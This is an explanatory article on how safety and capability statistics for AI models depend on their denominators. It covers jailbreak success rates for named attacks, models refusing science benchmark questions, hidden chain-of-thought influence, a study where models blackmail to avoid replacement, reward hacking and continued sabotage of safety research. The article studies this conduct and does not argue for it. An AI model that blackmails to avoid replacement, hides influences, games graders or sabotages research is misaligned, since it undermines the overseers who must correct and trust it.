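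Another proposal concerns attacks with adjustable settings. Researchers often try several settings and publish only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that they should also publish the average over all settings and the union, which is the share of requests that at least one setting broke. They tested PAIR and bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a letter code and then sends the request in that code. The results for Mistral 7B were:

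| Attack | Settings tried | Best setting | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Different settings break different requests, which is how Maple and colleagues answer the objection that the best result is the right one to publish because a competent attacker would use the best setting. They agree that the best result is worth reporting, but a developer who studied only the best setting for bijection learning would miss 19 of the 100 requests. An attacker who doesn't already know the best setting must also use attempts to find it.

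However, the union has the same problem as the comparison of 392 responses with one, because it gives bijection learning 36 attempts at each request and the best setting only one. Some or all of the 19-point difference might disappear if the best setting also had 36 attempts.

The average depends on which settings the researchers include. In six of the 36 settings, the "code" leaves all 26 letters unchanged. Those six have an average success rate of 65.7%, compared with 6.0% for the other 30. Leaving out the 30 would make the average four times as high without changing the attack. The best setting is also one of the six, so its 81% success rate may reflect Mistral's weak defenses more than the effect of the code. Sending the unmodified requests would show how much the attack adds to the success rate.

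All these measures count a request as broken after one success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, propose the opposite rule, under which an attack prompt counts only if it passes all of k checks. If each check has the same chance p of a harmful verdict, independently, then:

chance of passing all k checks = p^k

A prompt with a 50% chance of passing each check would pass all ten 0.1% of the time and at least one 99.9% of the time. Requiring it to pass all ten suits someone who wants a prompt that works reliably, but an attacker who needs one harmful answer can ignore the failures.

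In the paper's tests, going from one check to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the ranking of the attacks. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so that it gave the same verdict every time. The drop therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts on borderline responses, and does not show how often a prompt would work again on the model. The paper gives the size of its test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of these figures is hard to assess.

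Generating a new response for each check would measure the prompt's reliability more directly. But the result would still depend on k, because the prompt has to work every time and almost any prompt eventually fails. It would also leave out the effort of finding the prompt, which in this study could mean trying up to 10,000 versions of a request with Best-of-N. For someone who plans to reuse a prompt, the share of new attempts on which it works is a simpler measure, and it does not shrink as testers add attempts.

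### Equal calls with unequal attackers

Nguyen and colleagues warn that equal numbers of responses can take different amounts of computation. In tests by He and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed only one call to the target model per request to succeed on 60% of requests, but it made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same rate, but made only 7.1 attacker calls. Either attack could be cheaper, depending on the price of each kind of call.

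The right unit depends on what limits the attacker. If a commercial chatbot's provider suspends suspicious accounts, the main limit is probably the number of target calls. Anyone who downloads an open model can query it privately as often as their hardware allows, so computing power matters more. Some researchers count the total computation used by all the models involved, but outsiders can only estimate this for commercial models. He and colleagues report target calls and attacker calls separately, so they don't have to decide how many attacker calls equal one target call.

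Neither count includes human effort. CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models, with at most eight calls per request. The hard work was writing the templates beforehand, and the call count excludes that work and any failed drafts. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their method leaves out this effort, the length of the prompts and the price of the calls.

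The choice of attacker model can also affect an attack's success rate, even when the limit on calls to the target model stays the same. When He and colleagues replaced the attacker model with another of similar size, AutoDAN's success rate within 100 target calls rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The success rates of the other six attacks that used an attacker model changed by at most 5.1 percentage points.

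Changing the attacker can also distort comparisons between the models under attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) ran TAP and PAP on three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, of which 2.72% succeeded on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, appears to be the least robust.

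However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and used a newer attacker model. PAP's success rate changed the most, from 0.42% of requests on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Some of that increase may have come from a more persuasive attacker, and running the new attacker on Fable 5 would show how much. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 does not have this problem, because Franco used the same attacker on both. Attempts are also unequal across attacks, since one TAP attempt is a whole search with several prompts, while PAP gets no feedback from the model.

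Even when every model faces the same attacker, that attacker may be more skilled against the models it was trained on. Gray Swan used its automated attacker, Shade, to test Reflection's model on 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Shade had been trained against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing the results across models. That training may make Shade better at attacking Claude than other companies' models. If so, giving Shade the same number of attempts against each model would make Claude look less robust relative to the others than it is.

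## Leaving refused requests in or out

Even when two models face the same attacker and the same number of attempts, testers must decide whether to keep refused attempts in the denominator as safe outcomes or drop them. Dropping them gives a conditional rate, which is computed only among cases that meet a condition, here that the model did not refuse. Testers also use other conditions.

### Two models and two rankings

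If a refusal is never harmful, a simple identity links the two rates:

chance of harm = chance of not refusing × chance of harm given no refusal

In the invented log of 1,000 attempts, 16% of the responses were not refusals and half of those were unsafe, so 8% of all attempts were unsafe.

Models that differ in both factors can swap places depending on the rate. Suppose testers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to models A and B:

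| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 990 | 800 |
| Not refused | 10 | 200 |
| Harmful responses | 8 | 40 |
| Harmful, of responses that were not refusals | 80% | 20% |
| Harmful, of all requests | 0.8% | 4% |

Leaving out refusals makes A look four times as dangerous as B, while keeping them in makes it look five times as safe. The last row is the relevant one for someone worried about the harm these requests could do, because B gave 40 harmful answers and A gave 8. A's 80% rate with refusals left out is still useful to its developer, because it means that when A fails to refuse, little else prevents a harmful answer.

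The conditional rate can also change while the number of harmful answers stays the same. Of B's 200 responses that were not refusals, 40 were harmful and 160 were harmless. If an update made B refuse 150 of the requests it had answered harmlessly, B would still give 40 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, but out of only 50 non-refusals instead of 200. The conditional rate would rise from 20% to 80%, and anyone who tracked only that rate would think the update had made B much worse.

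The two rates also cover different requests, as with the cautious and lax models in the earlier example. Suppose A's ten requests are among B's 200, and B gave harmful answers to all ten. B's harmful rate on those ten is then 100%, compared with 80% for A.

A's conditional rate is also imprecise, because a model that refuses almost every request leaves few responses to study. With eight harmful responses out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

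### Scores that count a refusal as zero

StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, keeps refusals in the denominator and also grades the other responses. A language model decides whether each response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5, which are converted to run from 0 to 1. The score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

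"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other response. A non-refusal rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness has those ratings rescaled to 0.5 and 1, so it scores (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does incoherent text that is of no use to the attacker.

The average score over all requests equals the share of requests answered times the average score of those answers. An average of 0.1 could come from one perfect answer and nine refusals, or from ten answers that each score 0.1. Publishing the refusal rate alongside the score lets readers tell these cases apart.

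Souly and colleagues included quality in their scoring because many earlier judges had counted any response without a refusal as a success. They compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, covering 17 jailbreaks and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule that searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 higher than the human raters did on average, compared with 0.01 for their own judge. The rule's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while their judge's ranking correlated strongly with it (0.85).

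Their explanation is that attacks which get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less capable. Such an attack raises one factor in the identity and lowers the other, but the share of requests not refused reflects only the increase.

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, reported the average score over all tasks and a separate score for the tasks the model did not refuse. The separate score helps show whether an agent is still competent after an attack overcomes its refusals. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but cannot fill in the forms does less damage than one that can fill them in. As a measure of overall risk, though, this score has the same weakness as A's 80%.

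### Responses that did not open with a refusal

In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues used a conditional rate to find out why a defense worked on some models and failed on others. The defense, SAGE, tells the model to assess each request before answering it. The researchers sent disguised versions of 100 harmful requests to three open models, 100 times each. A program marked a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 400 characters.

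| Model | Opened with a refusal | Successful, of the other responses | Successful, of all attempts | Goals reached within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 6.7% | 4.69% | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.3% | 33.4% | 1.77% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.3% | 8.1% | 0.22% | 15% |

Llama looks the safest of the three by the conditional rate, but the attack reached about three times as many goals on Llama as on Qwen. In 63.6% of its responses, Llama wrote an analysis of the request but neither refused nor completed the task. These responses lower the conditional rate because they count in its denominator but not in its numerator.

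The conditional rate did help to explain why the defense failed on Llama. Of the three models, Llama had the lowest rate of harmful responses among those it didn't refuse, so the difference must come from the share of responses that got past the refusal stage, which was 68.2% for Llama and less than 4% for the other two.

Qwen's figures do not satisfy the simple identity. It did not refuse 3.7% of the time, and 3.7% × 33.4% gives 1.2%, well short of 1.77%. The rest came from responses that opened with a refusal and then completed the task anyway. These accounted for 31% of Qwen's harmful responses, and a tester who discarded everything that opened with a refusal would have missed them. When refusals can be harmful, the identity needs another term:

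chance of harm = (chance of not refusing × chance of harm given no refusal) + (chance of refusing × chance of harm given a refusal)

For Gemma the extra term was practically zero, and 2.7% × 8.1% gives the measured 0.22%.

### Benchmarks that Fable 5 partly refused

Testers who measure ability must also choose whether to count refused requests, but here a refusal lowers the score. The problem became prominent in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says the model's filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but they trigger far more often on science questions. Only Anthropic's own apps automatically passed flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal, and could choose to have Opus 4.8 try the prompt instead.

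The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 4.8 answered as a substitute on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. The firm published blended scores that included those answers.

Another testing firm, Vals AI, calculated scores in two ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the results for GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest questions in the science test GPQA. The score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

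If both figures come from the same runs, Fable 5 correctly answered between 89% and 100% of the questions that the filters did not stop. Opus 4.8 supplied the difference of 37.6 points, so the filters must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. They cannot have stopped more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly without help.

For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the third score exactly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, weaker models helped with 23 of 267 tasks. The published scores correspond to 227 successes with that help and 211 without it. Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 211 of the 244 tasks it handled alone.

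| Treatment of refused tasks | Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model takes over | 93.18% | 85.02% |
| Counted as failures | 55.56% | 79.03% |
| Left out | 89% to 100% | 86.5% |

Customers who let a weaker model take over can expect roughly the results in the top row, and those who don't can expect roughly the results in the middle row. The bottom row comes closest to measuring Fable's own ability, but only on tasks that the filters let through.

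The effect of including refusals depends on the test's subject. On the Vals Index, a broader measure of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5* (Vals AI, 2026) lists GPQA and Terminal-Bench 2.1 among the four benchmarks where Opus 4.8 mainly had to take over.

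Agents' Last Exam gives agents long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, according to Snorkel AI, one of its funders. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often because filters had flagged a science question. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and the composite rate for all tasks was 22.0%.

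These numbers are not quite consistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the composite should be 65% × 22.8% + 35% × 17.6%, or 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have left some refused tasks out of both groups, or averaged the results differently, so it is unclear which tasks are in each denominator.

### Why the remaining tasks are not a random sample

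Leaving out refused tasks can bias the score because the filters select by subject, whereas random refusals would only make it less precise. GPQA covers biology, chemistry and physics, and Fable 5's filters target biology and chemistry, so the remaining questions were probably weighted toward physics. A model's score on them could be higher or lower than on the full set, depending on how good it is at physics compared with the other two subjects.

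One way to check for this bias is to compare the two sets of tasks using a model that refused none of them. Agents' Last Exam allows this comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of what appear to be the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 24.0% of all tasks. For GPT-5.5, the tasks that Fable 5 refused were therefore about as hard as the others. The lower pass rate on the diverted tasks is probably due less to their difficulty than to Opus 4.8, which passed only 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself.

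Excluding even a few refused tasks can change which model scores higher in a close comparison. Tessl, a company that sells tools for programming agents, scored Fable 5 at 92.9 and Opus 4.8 at 92.0 on 917 tasks. It disclosed that it had excluded another 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 counted as zeros for Fable 5, its average would fall to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead as long as it averaged more than about 32 points on them.

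Whether a task counts as refused can also depend on how the model approaches it. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests on biology tasks. In most of them, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median interrupted run had executed four commands before the filters blocked it, and 40% of these runs had opened a biological data file. A run that gave up before opening the data might therefore stay in the denominator as an ordinary failure, while a more thorough run on the same task was blocked and excluded as a refusal.

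Added safeguards can reduce a model's success more on some tasks than on others. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with added safeguards, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compared the two releases on programming tasks. The success rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% for debugging from system records, but from 61.33% to 59.33% for integration tasks. Averaging the two would understate the loss for someone who mostly debugs and overstate it for someone who mostly does integration.

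### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Models also decline questions because they do not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests whether models can recall facts and whether they admit it when they cannot. Its best-known figure is the hallucination rate, which the paper describes as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. Nobody can observe directly what a model knows, so Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses every question that the model did not answer correctly:

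hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This denominator leaves out correct answers, which can put a model that makes fewer mistakes behind one that makes more. Suppose models E and F each face 100 questions and give no partial answers:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | 18 | 28 |
| Declined | 12 | 42 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 18% | 28% |
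| Wrong, of questions attempted | 20% | 48% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly (hallucination rate) | 60% | 40% |

F gave ten more wrong answers than E, and nearly half of F's attempts were wrong, yet F's hallucination rate is 20 percentage points lower. E's denominator is only the 30 questions it didn't answer correctly, so its 18 wrong answers produce a high rate.

Answering more questions correctly can even raise the rate. If F correctly answered 30 of the questions it had declined, it would have 60 right, 28 wrong and 12 declined. It would make the same mistakes, but its hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 70%.

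The rate still helps predict what a model will do when it lacks an answer, which matters to people who ask about obscure subjects. Users need wrong answers as a share of all questions to estimate how often the model will mislead them, and as a share of attempted questions to decide whether to trust an answer they have just received.

"Not answered correctly" is also an imperfect stand-in for "did not know". A lucky guess removes a question from the denominator as if the model had known the answer, and a wrong answer counts as a guess even if the model was sure of it. The remaining questions also differ between models, since those that a knowledgeable model misses are probably harder, on average, than those that a weak model misses.

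*Why Language Models Hallucinate* observes that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model would get a perfect rate, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores declined questions. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, E would score 52, F would score 2, and a model that declined everything would score 0.

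According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark's accuracy score makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index, and one minus its hallucination rate makes up another 5%. E would earn 9 of these 15 points, F would earn 6, and the model that declined everything would earn 5.

Journalists sometimes give the wrong denominator. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its published net score of 13.

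Hallucination rates differ widely among the most recent models. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in a recent ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. It gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones, and in this case its error rate is lower with all three denominators.

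GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, had a hallucination rate of 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis said the new model hallucinated half as much. Because accuracy also rose by four points, wrong answers as a share of all questions must have fallen by a slightly larger proportion than the hallucination rate did. The improvement is therefore large with either denominator.

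The apparent rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models is harder to interpret because Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy. This lowered most models' net scores. Removing a question that a model answers correctly reduces its accuracy but doesn't affect its hallucination rate, because the denominator of that rate excludes correct answers. The two rates are comparable only if Astra answered nearly all the removed questions correctly.

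Safety filters can also distort the hallucination rate. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, weaker models answered the questions that its filters blocked. If the firm had counted those questions as declined, each would have enlarged the denominator without adding a wrong answer. Suppose a filter blocked 20 of E's 100 questions, including 14 that E would have answered correctly and four that it would have answered wrongly. E would then have 56 right, 14 wrong and 30 declined. Its hallucination rate would fall from 60% to 32%, even though the model behind the filter was no more accurate and no more likely to decline when it could not answer correctly.

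## Rates that apply only when a condition is met

Testers impose many conditions besides "the model did not refuse". Some publish rates only for answers that a hint changed, or only for tasks that offered an easy way to cheat. Such rates can mislead when people repeat the figure without the condition. They can also mislead when the condition depends on what the testers want to compare, because the two sides of the comparison then contain different kinds of cases, which is a form of selection bias.

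In an invented example, an agent does 1,000 programming tasks before an update and the same 1,000 after it. The grading program has a flaw that the agent can exploit only if it opens the program's code.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent opened the code | 200 | 50 |
| Runs in which it cheated | 60 | 40 |
| Cheated, of runs in which it opened the code | 30% | 80% |
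| Cheated, of all runs | 6% | 4% |

Saying that the updated agent "cheats 80% of the time" drops the condition and overstates the rate twentyfold. Comparing the 80% with the earlier 30% suggests that the update encouraged cheating, although the agent cheated a third less often. The update mainly reduced the number of runs in which the agent opened the code without cheating, from 140 to 10. The 50 runs that still meet the condition are therefore unlike most of the earlier 200.

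### Admitting that a hint changed the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers hope to detect bad behavior by reading it. This works better if the text shows what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether it does, using multiple-choice questions asked with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the testers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

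The denominator leaves out hints that did not change the answer, since a model that ignores a hint has no influence to admit. This condition is easy to leave out when quoting the rate. In a second paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young criticizes treating such figures as fixed properties of a model, giving the example that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 39% of the time. Even that wording omits the condition, so read literally, the 39% is a share of all hints, including those DeepSeek-R1 ignored.

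Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind, which only reordered the options, changed few answers, and Young excluded it from the main results. The other five kinds gave 29,880 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of these (34%), and the model admitted this in its chain of thought in 7,161 of the 10,276 (69.7%). The 3,115 runs where it did not admit this are 30.3% of the runs where the hint changed the answer, but 10.4% of all 29,880 runs.

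DeepSeek-R1's admission rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of admission, and the model may have changed. Scoring the same 10,276 cases with a different method raised the combined rate for all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Models also differ in how often a hint sways them, so the least open model in these cases is not necessarily the one that hides the most influence overall:

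| Model | Hint changed the answer | Admitted, of those | Changed but not admitted, of all runs with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 13.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | about 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10.4% |

The last column is approximate because the first percentage covers all six kinds of hint and the second covers only five. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 have nearly the same admission rate, but DeepSeek-R1 followed hints without admitting it about twice as often. QwQ-32B had a higher admission rate than Seed-1.6-Flash but probably followed more hints without admitting it, because hints changed its answers more often.

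The average admission rate also gives more weight to the kinds of hint that changed more answers. The models admitted 79.4% of the changes caused by hints that claimed unauthorized access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those caused by a claim that the model had chosen the same answer earlier. The first kind changed 3,232 answers and the second 650, so the first has about five times the weight. If all five kinds had equal weight, the average would be 63.3% instead of 69.7%. Two models with the same admission rate for each kind of hint could still have different averages, because each kind may change a different share of their answers.

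Some cases may also meet the condition by chance. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 questions twice without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, testers would have attributed all 16 changes to the hints and counted the model as dishonest for not mentioning them. Suppose 30 of 100 eligible answers changed by chance, and the model admitted using the hint in 50 of the other 70. Its reported admission rate would be 50%, but the true rate, among the 70 answers the hint changed, would be 71%. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong answer, which reduces this problem because a random change is less likely to land on one particular wrong option.

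METR also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. The few runs in which it used them may be unusual. For instance, a model might be more likely to use a clue in runs where it discloses less of its reasoning, so counting only those runs would overstate how often it hides its reasoning. METR therefore wrote a prompt that led the Claude models to use the clues at least 95% of the time, so that nearly every run could be counted. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps of its reasoning.

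That result is hard to compare with Anthropic's 25% because METR accepted a chain of thought that showed the main steps, even if it never mentioned a clue. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably open even about complex clues. METR also calls its prompt rather unnatural. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets raised the admission rate to as much as 90% in some settings.

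### Blackmail and stated belief

In another 2025 study, on what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they faced replacement and could use blackmail to prevent it. In the main scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, and the lowest rate among five leading models was 79%, according to Fortune (2025).

Anthropic also split Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Opus 4 AI Blackmail Behavior Varies by Deployment Scenario* (2025) gives both rates, but describes the first as the rate when the model "believed" it was in real use. That is a different condition from the one Anthropic used, because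 testers can only read what a model writes.

The overall rate depends on the sizes of the two groups. If every run belongs to one of them and a share w stated that the scenario was real:

overall rate = w × 55.1% + (1 − w) × 6.5%

The combined rate would be 11.4% if one run in ten included a statement that the scenario was real, 30.8% if half did, and 50.2% if nine in ten did. No mix of the two groups can reach the 96% rate in the main scenario, so that rate cannot be an average of the two groups' rates.

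The gap of almost 49 points is often taken as the effect of believing that the scenario is real. But the model sorted its own runs into the groups, and something else may have influenced both what it wrote and what it did. Suppose, for example, that it reasons carefully in 500 runs and hastily in 500. Careful reasoning makes it more likely to notice the test and less likely to blackmail anyone, while the belief itself has no effect:

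| | Careful runs | Hasty runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that it was a test | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Blackmail in those runs | 20 (5%) | 30 (60%) | 50 (11%) |
| Stated that it was real | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Blackmail in those runs | 5 (5%) | 270 (60%) | 275 (50%) |

The split produces rates of 50% and 11%, similar to the published ones, even though the blackmail rate within each kind of run is the same whatever the model stated. A model might also decide on blackmail first and then write that the situation is real to justify it.

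A model's silence about testing is even weaker evidence of what it believes. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic includes in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the model mentioned a possible test in only 9.8% of runs that it started from scratch, but it was right 95% of the time when the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from imitations in pairs. The share of runs that mention testing also depends on the prompt. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that most open models almost never mention testing in agentic misalignment scenarios, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminates these mentions even in capable models.

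#### Changing the belief directly

To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change that belief and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in a betting task in which models' values biased their answers. A note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation made the models mention testing more often and greatly reduced the bias. However, the note also said that the prompt was designed to test the model's behavior, which the models might have taken as a request to behave well. A suspicion that a model forms by itself could have a smaller effect.

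Researchers can also write the beginning of the chain of thought themselves, with or without a remark about testing, and let the model continue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes mixed evidence on whether stated awareness of testing changes behavior. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff used this method and found that stated awareness had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved in benchmarks, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it increased refusals by Kimi K2.5 on the FORTRESS benchmark. Both results could be correct, since an effect in one model on one benchmark may not appear in others.

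A third approach changes the model's internal activity. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the chain of thought. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at the average level measured outside those sentences. Models had mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and did so in at most 1.4% after the change.

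When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues adjusted neurons in the open model QwQ-32B to suppress mentions of testing, the model also refused fewer harmful requests. This doesn't show that it had refused because it suspected a test, since refusals also fell in runs that had never mentioned one, and the text about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the decrease. About half came from the neurons' own contribution to refusal, which the researchers could preserve while still suppressing mentions of testing. Earlier experiments that adjusted "test awareness" inside a model may therefore have changed refusals directly. The study covered refusals in QwQ-32B rather than blackmail in Claude Opus 4, but its results are a strong reason not to treat the difference in rates between runs with different stated beliefs as a measure of the belief's effect.

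### Tasks that invite misbehavior

Testers can build a condition into a scenario instead of selecting the runs that meet it afterwards. In the blackmail study, the researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, so the 96% rate applies to situations with that choice. The same model can have a very low rate over ordinary tasks, because few of them involve that choice. As with categories of harm, the overall rate is an average of the rates for each kind of task, weighted by each kind's share of the total.

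The overall rate of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit from a grader without doing the task as intended, depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat. They found reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones. There were 105 cases in all, or about 16% to 17% of runs. Slightly more than half of the tasks were open-ended. If only one in ten had been, the same two rates would have produced an overall rate of 5.7%.

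An overall rate can be low even when a model misbehaves on every susceptible task, if those tasks are few. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports results separately for 145 unambiguous programming problems and 9 ambiguous ones, and found reward hacking far more often on the ambiguous problems. A model that cheated on all nine ambiguous problems and none of the others would have a combined rate of only 5.8%. The rate for the ambiguous problems alone is more informative but much less precise, because each problem accounts for 11 percentage points.

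Other researchers build the opportunity into their tasks, as in *BAITBENCH* (2026), where machine-learning tasks contain optional shortcuts. Judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. The task type mattered even more, with rates between 16.3% and 82.5%. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which shortcuts the designers chose, even when every task has one.

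On ordinary tasks, Gray Swan found much lower rates for some recent models. Its benchmark averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios, and the average was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Both models are newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so the difference from the 57.1% does not show how much the planted shortcuts matter. A low average can also hide frequent cheating in a few scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gemini 4 Hydrogen must have cheated in at least five scenarios, because cheating in every run of only four would give an average of 16%.

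The condition can also be that a task is hard for the model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let models cheat at Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle, each with five levels of difficulty. Most models cheated more often as the games became harder. A model that improves at a fixed set of tasks may therefore cheat less on them because it can solve more of them without cheating. *EvilGenie* found that reward hacking generally declined as models solved more problems, but could not rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

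### What conditional rates can measure

Conditional rates make rare behavior measurable. If a model misbehaves in one of 100,000 ordinary runs, testers need about a million runs to see ten cases. In a scenario that raises the rate to 10%, they need about 100.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Claude Opus 5 never did so in runs that it started from scratch. The institute then gave models the beginning of a run in which sabotage was already under way and measured how often they actively continued it. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 did so in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Because Opus 5 never began sabotage in the first test, only the second could show whether it would continue it. But the second test doesn't measure how often a model would begin, so 13.6% is not the overall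 rate at which Mythos 5 sabotages research.

Conditional rates can also isolate one step in a process. A model that ignored every hint would never conceal a hint's influence, but testers would not learn whether its chain of thought could be trusted when something did influence it. For someone designing a monitor that reads chains of thought, the admission rate (the share of hint-influenced runs in which the model admits the influence) is more useful than the share of all runs with hidden influence.

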